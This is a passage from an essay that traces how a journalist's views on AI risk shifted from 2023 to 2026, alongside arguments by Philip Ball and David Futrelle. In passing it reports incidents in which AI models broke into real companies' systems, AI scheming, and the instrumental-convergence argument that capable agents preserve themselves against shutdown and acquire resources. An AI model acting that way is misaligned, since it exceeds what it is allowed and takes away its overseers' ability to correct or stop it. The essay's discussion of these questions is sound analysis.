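Some writers still make the case that Wong made in 2023. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on old stories about intelligent machines and presenting its leaders as geniuses whose inventions ordinary people can't understand. He wrote it after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Ball objects that journalists assumed Coxon must know best because he had helped to build AI. In September he had gone further, arguing in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

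David Futrelle (2026) makes the opposite case in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation. He criticizes progressives who dismissed the summer's incidents and Coxon's warning as marketing. He argues that it makes little sense for an employee to promote his company by attacking it as he leaves, and that even people who doubt AI will go rogue should worry about criminals using similar agents to attack government websites or water systems.

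Ball has an answer to the point about Coxon, since he thinks people in the industry have come to believe their own myth. That would explain why a sincere person might be wrong, but it can't show that he is. Whether he is wrong depends on what AI systems can do and whether anyone can control them. Futrelle has the stronger argument here because the incidents provide evidence on both questions, and outside researchers examined the largest one, though at OpenAI's invitation.

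### A change of mind or a change in the evidence?

Intervening events explain much of the difference between Wong's first and third articles. In 2023 he wrote about chatbots, and his claim that they would not end civilization was true of the products he named. By 2026 he was writing about models that had broken into real companies' systems. He could have changed his tone in response without changing his principles.

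But in 2023 he had also relied on experts who doubted that AI would improve much, and they were wrong. He took a while to give up that doubt. In August 2025 he suggested that progress in reasoning models might already be reaching its limits, and that October he and Warzel wrote that new models were bringing smaller gains. The 2026 article opens by dating the start of the crisis to September 12, 2024, when OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, eleven months before his August 2025 article. He had already seen some of the warning signs, and he read them differently after the incidents.

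Wong's treatment of consciousness is the clearest evidence that he changed his mind. In 2023 he listed the fact that AI "is not sentient" among the truths hidden beneath Silicon Valley's myth. In 2025 he again reminded readers that these were tools, not sentient beings. In 2026 he wrote that scheming by AI had nothing to do with consciousness and used Meinke's point about shutdown to explain why. That argument is much older than the incidents. Häggström calls it instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, and traces it to work published in 2008 and 2014. Wong could have considered it when he interviewed Bengio and Hendrycks, though the incidents probably made it more persuasive.

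His distrust of the companies changed much less. In all three articles he objects to a few firms developing a powerful technology largely on their own terms. He treated this as a reason to doubt their warnings in 2023 and, by 2026, as a reason to fear their products.

Wong has not gone as far as Soares. In 2026 he describes dangers including theft, falsified medical trials, disinformation and stolen corporate secrets, but he neither predicts extinction nor estimates how likely it is. He also doesn't say in any of the three articles that he has changed his mind. In the second he recalls that in 2023 talk of extinction "struck many as a convenient way to distract" from AI's existing problems, but he doesn't mention that he had made a similar argument himself.
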